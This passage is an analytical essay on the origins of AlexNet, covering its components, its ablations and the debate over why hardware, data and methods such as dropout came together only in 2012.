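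| Backpropagation, popularised for neural networks (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams) | 1986 | Letting networks learn their own internal features | 26 |
| Convolutional design (Fukushima's neocognitron) | 1979 | Recognising handwritten characters and other patterns | 33 |
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation on images (LeCun) | 1989 | Reading handwritten digits | 23 |
| GPU (Nvidia) | 1999 | Drawing video games | 13 |
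| CUDA (Nvidia) | 2006 | Scientific computing in general | 6 |
| ImageNet (Li and colleagues) | 2009 | Training and comparing vision systems of every kind | 3 |

Only the two ideas were decades old. ImageNet and CUDA were recent, and GPUs fall in between, since those sold in 1999 were far slower than those of 2012 and much harder to use for anything except graphics. The common remark that AlexNet joined decades-old components is therefore about half right. The four parts were not all available before 2009, and nobody combined them for about three years after that.

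## What did AlexNet add to the parts it took over?

Combining the four main parts was not enough to beat the older methods. In July 2012, three months before the contest results, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, described a convolutional network trained by backpropagation on ImageNet photographs, using a GPU. Its single best guess was wrong on 48.6% of the test pictures, while the best hand-designed system was wrong on 45.7%. Compared with that network, AlexNet added dropout, a second GPU and a great deal of adjustment.

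### Where the weights and the arithmetic are

AlexNet has eight layers with learned weights, five convolutional and three fully connected. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 96 filters over the image, four pixels at a time. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours, and the 96 filters at 55 by 55 positions give 290,400 outputs. The next four layers have 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. After the first, second and fifth layers, max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid from 55 positions a side to 27, then 13, then 6, leaving 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units follow, and then a final layer of 1,000 outputs. The whole network has about 650,000 units.

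Based on the filter sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues give, AlexNet's five convolutional layers have about 2.3 million weights, or 4% of the total, but they do about 92% of the multiplications for each image, because each filter repeats its calculation at every position. The three fully connected layers do about 8% of the multiplications and have the other 58.6 million weights, about 38 million of which connect 9,216 numbers to the first 4,096 units.

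Convolution took most of the computing time, so it was the part worth speeding up with careful GPU code. Most of the risk of overfitting came from the fully connected layers, and the team used dropout only in those layers.

LeCun's 1998 network for reading handwritten digits makes a useful comparison, since it had much the same layout.

| | LeCun's network, 1998 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layers | 7, two of which only average | 8 |
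| Input | 32 × 32 pixels, grey | 224 × 224 pixels, colour |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Weights | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Multiplications per image | about 0.35 million | about 720 million |
| Training time | 2 to 3 days on one 200 MHz processor | 5 to 6 days on two GTX 580 cards |

LeCun's team made up to 20 passes through its training set, and Krizhevsky made about 90 through his. Based on the number of passes, images and multiplications per image, training AlexNet took nearly 200,000 times as much arithmetic but only about twice as long. The number of layers had hardly changed in 14 years, while almost everything else in the table had grown by a factor of 20 or more.

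### Rectified units

The units in LeCun's network passed their sums through tanh, a curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, and learning nearly stops where the curve is flat. At a sum of 3, for example, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so backpropagation multiplies the gradient by 0.01 at that unit and the weights behind it barely change. AlexNet instead used rectified linear units, which replace a negative sum with zero and pass on a positive one unchanged, so their slope is 1 for any positive sum.

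Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, once with rectified units and once with tanh units, choosing the best step size for each. The network with rectified units reached 25% training error six times faster. This measures how quickly a network fits its training pictures, not how well it does on new ones, and the team says the factor varies from one network to another. If it had also been six on ImageNet, one training run with tanh units would have taken about a month, and a single machine could have done about 11 full runs in a year instead of more than 60.

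The rule was Fukushima's, but Krizhevsky and his co-authors took it from *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Nair and Hinton, 2010), which found that rectified units learned better features for recognising objects than units with only two states. A year later, *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) used them in deep networks and presented the results as a step towards training such networks on labelled examples alone. So rectified units had recently been revived, and other laboratories were already using them, when AlexNet adopted them.

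Rectified linear units also have a problem that tanh units do not. If a unit's weighted sum is negative for every picture, its output and gradient are always zero, so it never learns. The Toronto group prevented this by starting the biases in several layers at 1, which made most sums positive at first. They write that they chose the spread of the random starting weights by trying different values until one worked, which usually took a few attempts.

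### More pictures from the same pictures

Krizhevsky's team had too few labelled photographs to train 60 million weights, so it made altered copies of the ones it had. It cut random squares of 224 by 224 pixels out of photographs of 256 by 256, and also used their mirror images. With 32 positions in each direction and two orientations, each photograph yields 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions. These are very similar, so they help far less than 2,048 times as many photographs would, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network. The CPU prepared each batch of pictures while the GPUs worked on the previous one, so the extra pictures added no training time.

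Training on altered copies of images was well established before AlexNet. In 1998 LeCun's team added 540,000 distorted digits to its 60,000 originals, which cut the error from 0.95% to 0.8%. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues shifted their CIFAR-10 training pictures by up to 5%, which cut the error from 28.9% to 20.3%.

Krizhevsky and his co-authors also altered the colours of the training images. They found the main ways colour varies across the training set, then shifted each image's colours by random amounts in those directions. An object is still the same object in different light, so the label stays correct. This lowered the top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's best guess is wrong, by more than one percentage point. They cite earlier work on enlarging datasets but none for this method.

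### Dropout

Dropout is the closest AlexNet comes to a new idea. AlexNet applies it to the first two fully connected layers, and the units it switches off for a given training image take no part in the forward or backward pass. At test time all the units are on, and the network halves their outputs to compensate for having twice as many active.

Hinton and colleagues, who include all three of AlexNet's authors, give two reasons why dropout should help. First, a unit can't rely on particular other units being present, so it has to learn something useful by itself. Second, each picture trains a slightly different network, and all these networks share their weights. Using every unit at half strength after training then approximates the average of a huge number of networks. Averaging many models was already a standard way to reduce error, and Hinton and colleagues call dropout an extreme form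 of bagging, a 1990s method that trains each model on a different random selection of examples. Training many large networks separately would have taken far too long, but dropout only about doubled the training time.

"Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors" (2012) tested dropout on photographs from the 2010 ImageNet contest, whose winner had a top-1 error of about 47%. The network's top-1 error was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it.

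According to the paper's appendix, the network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because these overfitted badly. (The main text implies that both networks had them, but the appendix is more specific.) The appendix adds that the large layers made results worse without dropout and much better with it. This is a clear case of complements, since the layers helped only with dropout, and dropout had its full effect only in a network with layers of that size.

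### The convolution code and the second card

By 2011, neural networks, including convolutional ones, had already been run on GPUs. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reports that until 2007 a programmer could use a GPU only by translating the problem into graphics operations, and that convolutional networks described by Scherer and Behnke in 2009 ran about a hundred times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. Cireşan and colleagues report that their own code of January 2011 ran 10 times faster on a GPU for small networks and more than 60 times faster for the largest, where one pass through the training pictures took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. Two of their four cards were GTX 580s, the model Krizhevsky used.

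Krizhevsky's code, cuda-convnet, performed a known task, but such code was hard to write well. Cireşan and colleagues call optimising it by hand "very time-consuming and error prone". Their GPU program used numbers too imprecise for the usual gradient check, so they compared its results with those of a slower, more accurate version on an ordinary processor. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky wrote cuda-convnet for CIFAR-10, then extended it to run on several GPUs after Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet.

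Krizhevsky split the network across two GTX 580 graphics cards because the network he wanted did not fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one. He put half of the filters on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers, which limited the time spent copying data. For instance, the third layer's filters take in everything from the second layer, while the fourth layer's filters take in only the third-layer results on their own card. In every run, the split also led the first-layer filters on one card to respond mostly to edges regardless of colour, and those on the other card mostly to colour.

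The two-GPU network had a top-1 error 1.7 percentage points lower and a top-5 error 1.2 points lower than a one-GPU network with half as many filters in most convolutional layers, and it trained slightly faster. The gain in accuracy comes from the network's size, not from the second GPU itself. It probably understates the effect of doubling the network, since the smaller one kept its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers at nearly full size.

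### Two smaller changes

Local response normalisation reduces a unit's output when other filters respond strongly at the same place in the picture. AlexNet divides each output by

(2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

where S is the sum of the squared outputs of five neighbouring filters at that position, including the unit's own. Suppose a unit's output is 50. If its four neighbours are at 0, the formula reduces the 50 to about 27. If each neighbour is at 100, the 50 becomes about 13. Strong responses therefore compete with each other, roughly as neighbouring nerve cells do. The method resembles one that Jarrett and colleagues had published in 2009.

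The other change was to max-pooling, which usually divided the grid into separate squares and kept the largest value in each. AlexNet used 3-by-3 squares spaced two positions apart, so they overlapped, and the team noticed that networks built this way were slightly harder to overfit.

The ledger below leaves out backpropagation, convolution and the dataset, whose ages the previous table gave.

| Ingredient | Earlier source | Standing in 2012 |
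|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | Yamaguchi, 1990; Weng, 1993 | Old |
| Shifted and mirrored pictures | Distorted digits, LeCun, 1998 | Old |
| Averaging several networks | Model averaging, 1990s | Old |
| Rectified units | Fukushima, 1969; Nair and Hinton, 2010 | Old, recently revived |
| GPU convolution | Several groups from 2006 | Recent, but Krizhevsky wrote his own code |
| Response normalisation | Jarrett and colleagues, 2009 | New variant |
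| Overlapping pooling | Separate pooling squares | Unusual variant |
| Split across two GPUs | Parallel columns, Cireşan, 2011 | New variant |
| Random colour changes | None cited | New |
| Dropout | Hinton and colleagues, July 2012 | New |

### What the ablations measured

Krizhevsky and colleagues changed one thing at a time and reported the difference in percentage points. Most of the figures are for images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, but the figure for averaging five networks is for images from the 2012 contest.

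| Change | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| More filters, on two GPUs | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Response normalisation | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Random colour changes in training | more than −1 | not given |
| Averaging predictions for ten patches of each test picture | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Averaging five networks | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| Removing a middle convolutional layer | about +2 | not given |

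Removing a middle layer hurt AlexNet's accuracy more than the layer's size would suggest, since each has only about 1% of the network's weights. The team used this as evidence that depth mattered.

The second graphics card, normalisation and overlapping pooling together cut top-5 error by 2.7 percentage points. On the 2010 images, AlexNet's top-5 error was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published hand-designed system. If the gains add up, which is only roughly true, a version of AlexNet without any of the three would still have led by about six points.

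The smallest gains may also be partly luck. The team gives one figure for each change and doesn't report how much the error varies between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Cireşan and colleagues measured this for their own networks and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and about half a point on NORB, a set of photographs of toys. A gain of 0.3 points is close to the size of this random variation.

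The larger problem is that the team never tested how much the data or the GPUs contributed. Measuring ImageNet's contribution would require training the same network on fewer photographs, say a tenth of them, and the paper reports no such run. Its only test of dataset size added images instead. A single network trained first on 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then on the contest's images, had a top-5 error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for one trained only on the contest's images. The first network also had an additional convolutional layer, so the extra images may not explain the whole improvement.

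A slower chip would in principle have produced much the same network eventually, so removing the GPUs would have changed AlexNet's training time but not its error. A more sensible test holds the training time fixed. Cireşan and colleagues found that an ordinary processor was 60 times slower than a GPU for their largest networks. At that ratio, two processors would have completed one and a half of AlexNet's 90 passes through the training data in the same five or six days. Krizhevsky could not have tuned a network by retraining it repeatedly at that speed.

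### Why the score is sometimes 15.3% and sometimes 16.4%

The two scores differ because of the extra images. The 16.4% entry averaged five networks. The 15.3% entry added two more, which the team had first trained on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011. The 15.3% figure is probably better known because the paper's abstract gives only that score, compared with the runner-up's 26.2%, and does not mention the extra images.

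The final AlexNet paper gives a top-5 error of 17.0% and a top-1 error of 37.5% on the test pictures from the 2010 contest, and a network of 650,000 units. The team ran most of its experiments on the 2010 pictures because the organisers had published the correct labels for them but had not published the labels for 2012. The conference's website still displays an older abstract with a top-5 error of 18.9%, a top-1 error of 39.7% and 500,000 units.

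The ImageNet organisers' analysis found that AlexNet did better than the runner-up on nearly all the contest's categories, so its lead did not depend on a few easy ones. The team also won the second task, which required a system to mark where the object was as well as name it. According to the ImageNet results, its error on that task was 33.5%, or 34.2% without the extra images, compared with 50.0% for the next team, from Oxford.

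### Final assembly or invention?

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that most of the credit belongs to people outside the Toronto team. He thinks LeCun would have found AlexNet's design and training method very familiar in 1989. In his view, the difference came from the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and who built Google's image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA, while Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did the "final assembly". He attributes the breakthrough to tens of thousands of small, unnoticed discoveries rather than a single one.

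The table supports much of Karpathy's view. Almost every row has a precedent, and the new variants each lowered the error rate by a point or two. Hinton and colleagues similarly describe their own July network as a kind "developed by the joint efforts of many groups over many years". The growth in computing power also supports Karpathy, since no technique in the table would have made a network of this size trainable without hardware that could do nearly 200,000 times as much work in about the same time.

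The opposing view is that the team's year of tuning, its GPU code and dropout were themselves inventions, and that the old parts would not have worked together without them. These three should be judged separately. The code was necessary, but someone else could have supplied it, because Cireşan's group had a comparable program running on the same model of card by January 2011.

The value of the tuning is harder to measure, but a comparison with the July network gives a rough idea. The July network's top-1 error with dropout was 42.4%, and AlexNet's on the same test pictures was 37.5%, which is 4.9 points lower. The larger network on two cards accounts for about 1.7 of these points and the colour changes for a little over one, assuming that the July network did not use them. Response normalisation, overlapping pooling and rectified units were already in the July network, so they account for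 none of the difference. About two points remain, and they presumably came from many small decisions. The team dropped some complicated wiring from the July design, in which each group of filters took its input from a random selection of earlier ones. It manually divided the learning rate by ten whenever the error on held-out pictures stopped falling. It also found that the network needed weight decay, a slight constant pull of every weight towards zero, to learn even its training pictures, although people normally use weight decay only to prevent overfitting.

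Dropout is the strongest argument against the assembly view. The July network without it combined ImageNet, a GPU, convolution, backpropagation and most of the smaller components, but did slightly worse than the 2010 winner. Subtracting the 4.9 points gained from later improvements would bring its top-1 error to roughly 43.7%, two points better than the best hand-designed system, whereas AlexNet was eight points better. The estimate is crude because the improvements might have been worth more or less without dropout. But computer vision researchers could have ignored a two-point lead much more easily.

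So the claim that AlexNet's result needed no new parts is too strong. At least one part, dropout, was only months old and came from the same laboratory as AlexNet. But dropout was a remedy for overfitting, and a group without it could have looked for another remedy or gathered more images. A substitute for the ImageNet photographs or the GPUs would have been much harder to find.

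## Why were the parts not put together earlier?

LeCun trained a convolutional network on images by backpropagation in 1989, 23 years before AlexNet. Researchers usually attribute the gap to slow computers, a lack of labelled images, missing techniques, or a lack of belief in neural networks. All four could be true at once, but they imply different dates for when the breakthrough could first have happened. For most of them, that date can be roughly estimated from the numbers.

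### What the pioneers blamed

Hinton discussed the question in a lecture for a 2012 course. By the late 1990s, according to the notes published as *Deep Neural Networks*, most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. The popular explanation was that it made poor use of several hidden layers and that support vector machines worked better and took less expertise. Hinton disagreed. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a transcript of the lecture, he says that the computers were thousands of times too slow, the labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and the networks were too small and started from badly chosen weights. A later version of his list, used in University of Waterloo course slides, says the datasets were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow. It also says that researchers used the wrong "non-linearity",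 the fixed rule that each unit applies to its sum.

Comparing LeCun's 1989 network with AlexNet supports Hinton's figures of "hundreds" for the data and "millions" for the computers. LeCun's team had 7,291 training images, and AlexNet had about 165 times as many. The 1989 network did some 64,000 multiplications per image and processed about 168,000 images during training, counting repeats. AlexNet did about 720 million multiplications on each of 108 million. That is roughly seven million times as much arithmetic in less than twice the time, so Krizhevsky's machine was about four million times faster. Hinton did not name a starting year, and a later one would make both numbers smaller.

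Before AlexNet, the pioneers knew that they lacked labelled data and speed, but Hinton, at least, was planning for labels to stay scarce. On a slide hosted by the University of Toronto, he objected that backpropagation needs labelled data although almost all data is unlabelled, and that it learns very slowly in networks with several hidden layers. In the abstract of a talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he proposed to solve both problems by first training a network on unlabelled data and then adjusting it on a smaller labelled set. Krizhevsky instead trained AlexNet from random weights, using labels that Li's team had supplied. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) call it "an unexpected and pleasant surprise" that rectified units made deep networks easy to train without the preliminary training.

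### Karpathy's rebuilt digit reader

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy tested several of the explanations on one system. He rebuilt the ZIP code reader that LeCun's team had described in 1989, then improved it with later techniques. The network has only 9,760 weights and identifies the digit in a 16-by-16-pixel grayscale image. LeCun's team made 23 passes through the training digits, which took three days on a Sun workstation. The same training took 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

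LeCun's original network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, and Karpathy's copy misread 82. Karpathy could not reproduce the result exactly because the original digits seem to be lost and LeCun's paper left out some details. He shrank a sample of the later MNIST digits to the right size and guessed at the missing details.

He then made four changes, one on top of another:

- The 1989 network aimed each of its ten outputs at +1 or −1, and LeCun's team penalised the squared difference. Karpathy turned the outputs into probabilities and penalised a low probability for the correct digit.
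- He replaced the plain training rule with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.
- He shifted the training pictures by up to one pixel.
- He added a mild form of dropout and replaced the tanh units with rectified ones.

In a separate test, he kept the old methods but trained on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many. Finally, he combined the larger dataset with the new methods.

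| Version | Passes through the training set | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's network, 1989 | 23 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 23 | 82 |
| + probabilities as outputs | 23 | 87 |
| + AdamW | 23 | 72 |
| + shifted pictures | 60 | 43 |
| + dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |
| Old methods, 50,000 digits | 100 | 54 |
| New methods, 50,000 digits | not given | 24 |

After the first two changes, the network made no errors on its training digits but 72 on the test digits, so it was overfitting. The largest improvements then came from shifting the pictures and from dropout, which both help when there are too few examples. Similarly, dropout took AlexNet from slightly behind the hand-designed systems to well ahead of them.

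On this task, new techniques helped more than new data. If the two gains had been independent, combining them would have left about 82 × (32/82) × (54/82) = 21 errors. The actual number was 24, so the gains overlap slightly if at all, and a difference of three errors could easily be luck. Karpathy also checked his progress on the same test digits, which probably makes the final figures look slightly better than they should.

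The improvements would have needed much more computing time in 1989. Karpathy estimated that the new techniques would have lengthened training from three days to almost 12. The larger dataset would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation, because a hundred passes through 50,000 digits is five million pictures, about 30 times as many as in the original training. He expected further gains to come mainly from a larger network, which would have needed still more time, and concluded that in 1989 he would soon have been stuck without a bigger computer.

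In a follow-up post, *nature of progress in deep learning*, Karpathy argues more generally that computing infrastructure and software have limited deep learning for decades. He cannot think of any single thing that could have brought AlexNet ten years earlier. His best suggestion is to support the large organisations that improve chips, storage and software a little at a time.

Handwritten digits are a much easier problem than photographs, so the experiment can't show how far better techniques alone would have taken a vision system in the 1990s. Karpathy also tried the 1989 network on an A100, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips at the time, and it trained more slowly than on his laptop, most likely because the network was so small. A GPU is useful only for training big networks, so researchers had little reason to want one when everyone's networks were small.

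### When could someone have afforded the computing?

Karpathy's result suggests asking the same question about AlexNet, namely how much less computing it would have taken with later methods. Hernandez and Brown worked this out at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained later networks until each one matched AlexNet's accuracy, a top-5 score of 79.1% in their own rerun. To measure the computing each network used, they multiplied the operations per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes over them.

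AlexNet needed 3.1 teraflop/s-days of compute. A teraflop/s-day is the work of a computer doing a trillion operations a second for a day. EfficientNet, a network from 2019, needed 0.069, which is 44 times less. Better methods therefore halved the necessary compute every 16 months. Over the same seven years, chips improving at the Moore's law rate of a doubling every two years would have gained a factor of 11.

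The 44-fold gain is about 5.5 doublings, which would take 11 years if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years. If researchers had known the methods of 2019 all along, the compute to train a network as good as AlexNet would have cost the same in about 2001 as AlexNet's did in 2012.

The estimate depends on how one counts. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If Krizhevsky had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one, which would take about a year off the 11. For the later networks, Hernandez and Brown also lowered the step size smoothly instead of cutting it suddenly. This simple change, which could have been made before 2019, often improved the measured efficiency by two to four times.

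Hardware did not improve smoothly. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson et al., 2020) estimates that moving neural networks to GPUs at first made them 5 to 15 times faster, and more than 35 times faster by 2012. In 2001, nobody had a convenient way to run a neural network on a GPU. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs in five to six days, so one would have needed about 11 days if the network had fitted on it. An ordinary processor of 2012, 35 times slower, would have taken more than a year. With the methods of 2019 it would have taken about nine days, so the later methods save roughly as much time as the GPU did.

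The processors of 2001 were slower still. Processor performance doubled every year and a half until 2003 and every two years until 2010 (Dean, 2019, *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*). If the second rate continued to 2012, a processor of 2001 was nearly 60 times slower than one of 2012, and the nine days become well over a year. Fifty processors could have done the work in ten days if it had divided perfectly among them. A well-equipped laboratory could therefore have trained a network as good as AlexNet in about 2001, but a graduate student with a gaming computer could not.

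It is also somewhat circular to assume that researchers in 2001 could have used the methods of 2019, because some of the methods that would have saved them compute took a great deal of compute to find. Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain partly to architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs and keeps the best. OpenAI notes in its summary of their work that the count covers only the final training run, and that such searches widen the gap between that run and the total compute used in development.

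### The photographs did not exist

In 2001, even a researcher with the methods of 2019 and a room full of processors would have lacked the data to train on. Those methods achieved their 44-fold gain by halving the arithmetic per pass and cutting the number of passes from AlexNet's 90 to about four, a factor of 22. Each pass still went through all 1.2 million labelled photographs, so better methods did not remove the need for data.

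The datasets of the time held tens of thousands of labelled images at most, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton point out in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Li's team reached millions only with the help of Mechanical Turk, which opened around 2005, so it seems AlexNet could not have been built before about 2007.

Li and Deng expected students to need 18 years to label all of ImageNet, but the contest used only a small part of it, 1.2 million images. If the work grew in proportion to the number of images, the students could have labelled these in about a year and a half. Google opened its image search in 2001, so a determined group could have had a training set of this size by about 2003 without Mechanical Turk, though it would have had to pay a lot in student wages.

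Before Li, no one had tried to build a dataset of a million labelled photographs, partly because few people in computer vision thought one was worth having. A mentor told Li, "You've taken this idea way too far," Understanding AI reports. Researchers working on handwriting and speech had collections of labelled examples long before such a dataset of photographs existed.

### Gwern's argument that the delay was built in

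If computing power and photographs could both have been ready by about 2003, why weren't they? Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI and statistics, argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that no one could have justified the expense before seeing the result. The text is a draft, and the copy in circulation is on a wiki that other people run. He wrote it for *2019 News*, his newsletter's annual summary, where he makes the shorter point that neural networks kept improving with size far beyond the scale at which critics had said they would stop. His finished essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) makes much of the same case.

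One argument is that, with the right techniques, someone could have built an impressive neural network on an existing supercomputer years before 2012, and the result would have justified more investment. But researchers could discover those techniques only by running many prototypes that failed, and no one would give them a supercomputer for that. They had to wait until chips were cheap enough for a project with almost no funding to do this. The techniques then emerged, and their success justified building larger datasets and networks.

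Competition between methods lengthened the delay. When computers are weak and data is scarce, researchers can get better results by building knowledge of the problem into the system, as the designers of hand-made image features did. A general method that learns everything from data performs worst under these conditions. It loses contests, then funding and students, so it has a poor record when computers become fast enough. Gwern calls this an "epistemic trap". Meanwhile, the available computers become able to support a much better system than anyone has built. This hardware overhang lasts until a single GPU is enough to set a record.

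Karpathy's experiment supports part of this. Changing the outputs to probabilities, which is now standard, raised the number of errors from 82 to 87. He found that rectified units on their own gave no substantial improvement in his small network, and that many later inventions, such as residual connections (links that let a signal skip layers), help only in much larger ones. A researcher in 1989 who had tried these ideas one at a time would have had good reason to drop them. Gwern makes the same point about residual connections, which he says were introduced in the 1980s to no effect.

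Other parts of the experiment count against Gwern's premise that the right techniques required vast numbers of expensive trials. Shifting the pictures cut the errors from 72 to 43 on a problem of 1989 size, and dropout and rectified units together cut them further to 32. Anyone with a workstation and two weeks could have seen these gains. LeCun's group was training on distorted digits by 1998. Dropout is a simple change to a program, and a lack of computing power does not explain why nobody proposed it in the 1990s. The premise is therefore true of some techniques and false of others, including the one AlexNet needed most.

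Gwern supports his argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* with a story from Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google. Norvig recalls that Hinton visited Berkeley in about 1981, when Norvig was a student there, and gave a talk on neural networks. Norvig and his friends then wrote a network from scratch and tried it on a real problem. It ran overnight and for another day without settling on an answer, so they went back to their usual methods. Gwern estimates that a 2020 GPU could do the same computation in less than a millisecond.

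The story shows how easily a discouraging result could end a line of research. It is weaker evidence about computing power. Rumelhart did not find backpropagation until 1982, and Hinton at first argued against it. If Norvig has the year right, the students were therefore probably using some other learning method, and more computing power might not have saved their work.

### Were the supercomputers of the time big enough?

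Gwern's strongest conclusion is that neural networks could not have succeeded in the 1970s and brought later advances decades earlier. He thinks that introducing backpropagation in the 1950s or convolution in the 1970s would have made little difference.

For the 1970s and 1980s he is almost certainly right. Dean wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks in parallel, and believed that using 64 processors instead of one would be enough for much more interesting tasks. He now thinks they needed about a million times more computing power. In an interview for Web of Stories, a founder of Thinking Machines, which built supercomputers in the 1980s, recalls that people did run neural networks on its machine but that it was "thousands of times too slow".

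By the late 1990s, supercomputers had become fast enough to train AlexNet. The training took 3.1 teraflop/s-days of computation, which Krizhevsky's two graphics cards did in about five and a half days, at a little over half a trillion operations per second. ASCI Red, a supercomputer that the American government used to simulate nuclear explosions, passed a trillion operations per second on the standard benchmark at the end of 1996. At that speed it would have reached AlexNet's accuracy in about three days, or in under two hours with the methods of 2019. Neural networks would have run far below benchmark speed on it, because its thousands of processors would have had to keep exchanging weights. At a tenth of the benchmark speed, training would have taken about a month with AlexNet's methods, or 17 hours with those of 2019.

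Computers powerful enough to train AlexNet existed from about 1997, a hardware overhang of some 15 years. Gwern agrees, and cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that supercomputers powerful enough for AI would exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. Moravec expected AI progress to wait until enough computing power cost about $1,000. Gwern estimates that the computer that trained AlexNet cost perhaps $1,500.

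ASCI Red had enough computing power for one training run but not for a research programme. Krizhevsky spent a year retraining his network. At a month per run, a year on ASCI Red would have given him only 12 attempts. The machine cost tens of millions of dollars, and he would have had to persuade its owners that training his network was a better use of it than its intended one. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that, going by raw power, supercomputers should be showing signs of intelligence any day. He concluded that "we are missing something very fundamental". Gwern replies that nobody was trying, and that the people who might have tried already had the main ideas.

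Gwern's views on this are somewhat inconsistent. In the draft he says that the trap was intrinsic to neural networks and that an earlier success was impossible. But in a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he calls it "an indictment of that era" that graduate students could do all the cutting-edge AI research of around 2010 on about $1,000 of hardware, which makes sense only if people then could have acted differently. Another footnote claims that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, was feasible "decades ago" with the world's computing resources and science budgets. That is doubtful, because GPT-3 took 3.64 million teraflop/s-days to train. The fastest computer of 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator, ran at about 36 teraflop/s and would have needed around 280 years. Unlike AlexNet, GPT-3 had no overhang at the turn of the century.

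Gwern's claim holds only in a narrower form than the one in his draft. The deep learning boom could not have happened decades earlier, because the machines were too slow. Building an AlexNet in about 2003 was possible, but it would have required a supercomputer or a large cluster, a labelled dataset that nobody wanted, and a good deal of luck in choosing techniques. No sensible funder at the time would have paid for it.

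### The hardware lottery

Gwern treats the delay as the natural result of how general methods improve. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, puts more weight on chance. She coined the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost for decades is the deep neural network.

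For most of that time, the computer industry had good reasons to build only general-purpose processors. Their speed doubled so regularly that a specialised chip, which took years and a lot of money to develop, could be obsolete soon after it appeared. But a general-purpose processor fetches data from memory through a single narrow channel, which slows the multiplication of large matrices, the main work of a neural network. Several groups built specialised machines for neural networks in the late 1980s and the 1990s. According to Hooker, these were promising but short-lived, because each new version required new custom chips and there was no consumer market to pay for them.

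GPUs had a market in video games. Hooker compares them to the phonograph, which Edison meant for recording the last words of the dying. He was disappointed when people used it for popular music. Hooker illustrates the difference the chips made with two systems that learned to recognise cats. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team needed two processor cores and four GPUs.

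Software also helps explain why AI based on explicit rules, the rival to neural networks, stayed popular for so long. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules very well and neural networks badly. Most neural network researchers had to write their programs in lower-level languages such as C++. Convenient tools came only in the 2000s, with Lush and Torch.

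Hooker overstates the limits of ordinary processors when she writes that training networks with multiple layers wasn't possible on them. LeCun's team trained a seven-layer network on one in 1998 in two or three days. Slow hardware limited the size of networks and datasets much more than the number of layers. The Thinking Machines computer was also far too slow, though accounts of its design differ. Hooker describes it as a machine that favoured logic programming, while the founder implies that the company designed it with neural networks in mind.

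If the hardware lottery is the right description, neural networks had bad luck with the hardware in 1989, but games may later have brought the breakthrough forward. People who wanted better-looking games paid for much of the development of GPUs, which neural network researchers could then use. Without GPUs, an ordinary processor that doubled in speed every two years would have needed about ten years to make up a factor of 35, and by 2019 Dean expected processors to double in speed only about every 20 years. Researchers would have found other ways round the problem, such as Google's use of thousands of cores, but these were out of reach for two graduate students in Toronto.

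Hooker admits that it is hard to test whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. For AlexNet, the best evidence for her view is how quickly GPUs changed the results once researchers tried them. This evidence does not show that neural networks had always been better than the methods that displaced them in the 1990s. Researchers had sensible reasons to prefer support vector machines, which gave repeatable results without much expertise and rested on a better theory.

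### How much did disbelief cost?

In an interview quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors, says that all the ideas already existed but data and compute were missing. He says researchers also needed the conviction that existing methods would work with enough of both.

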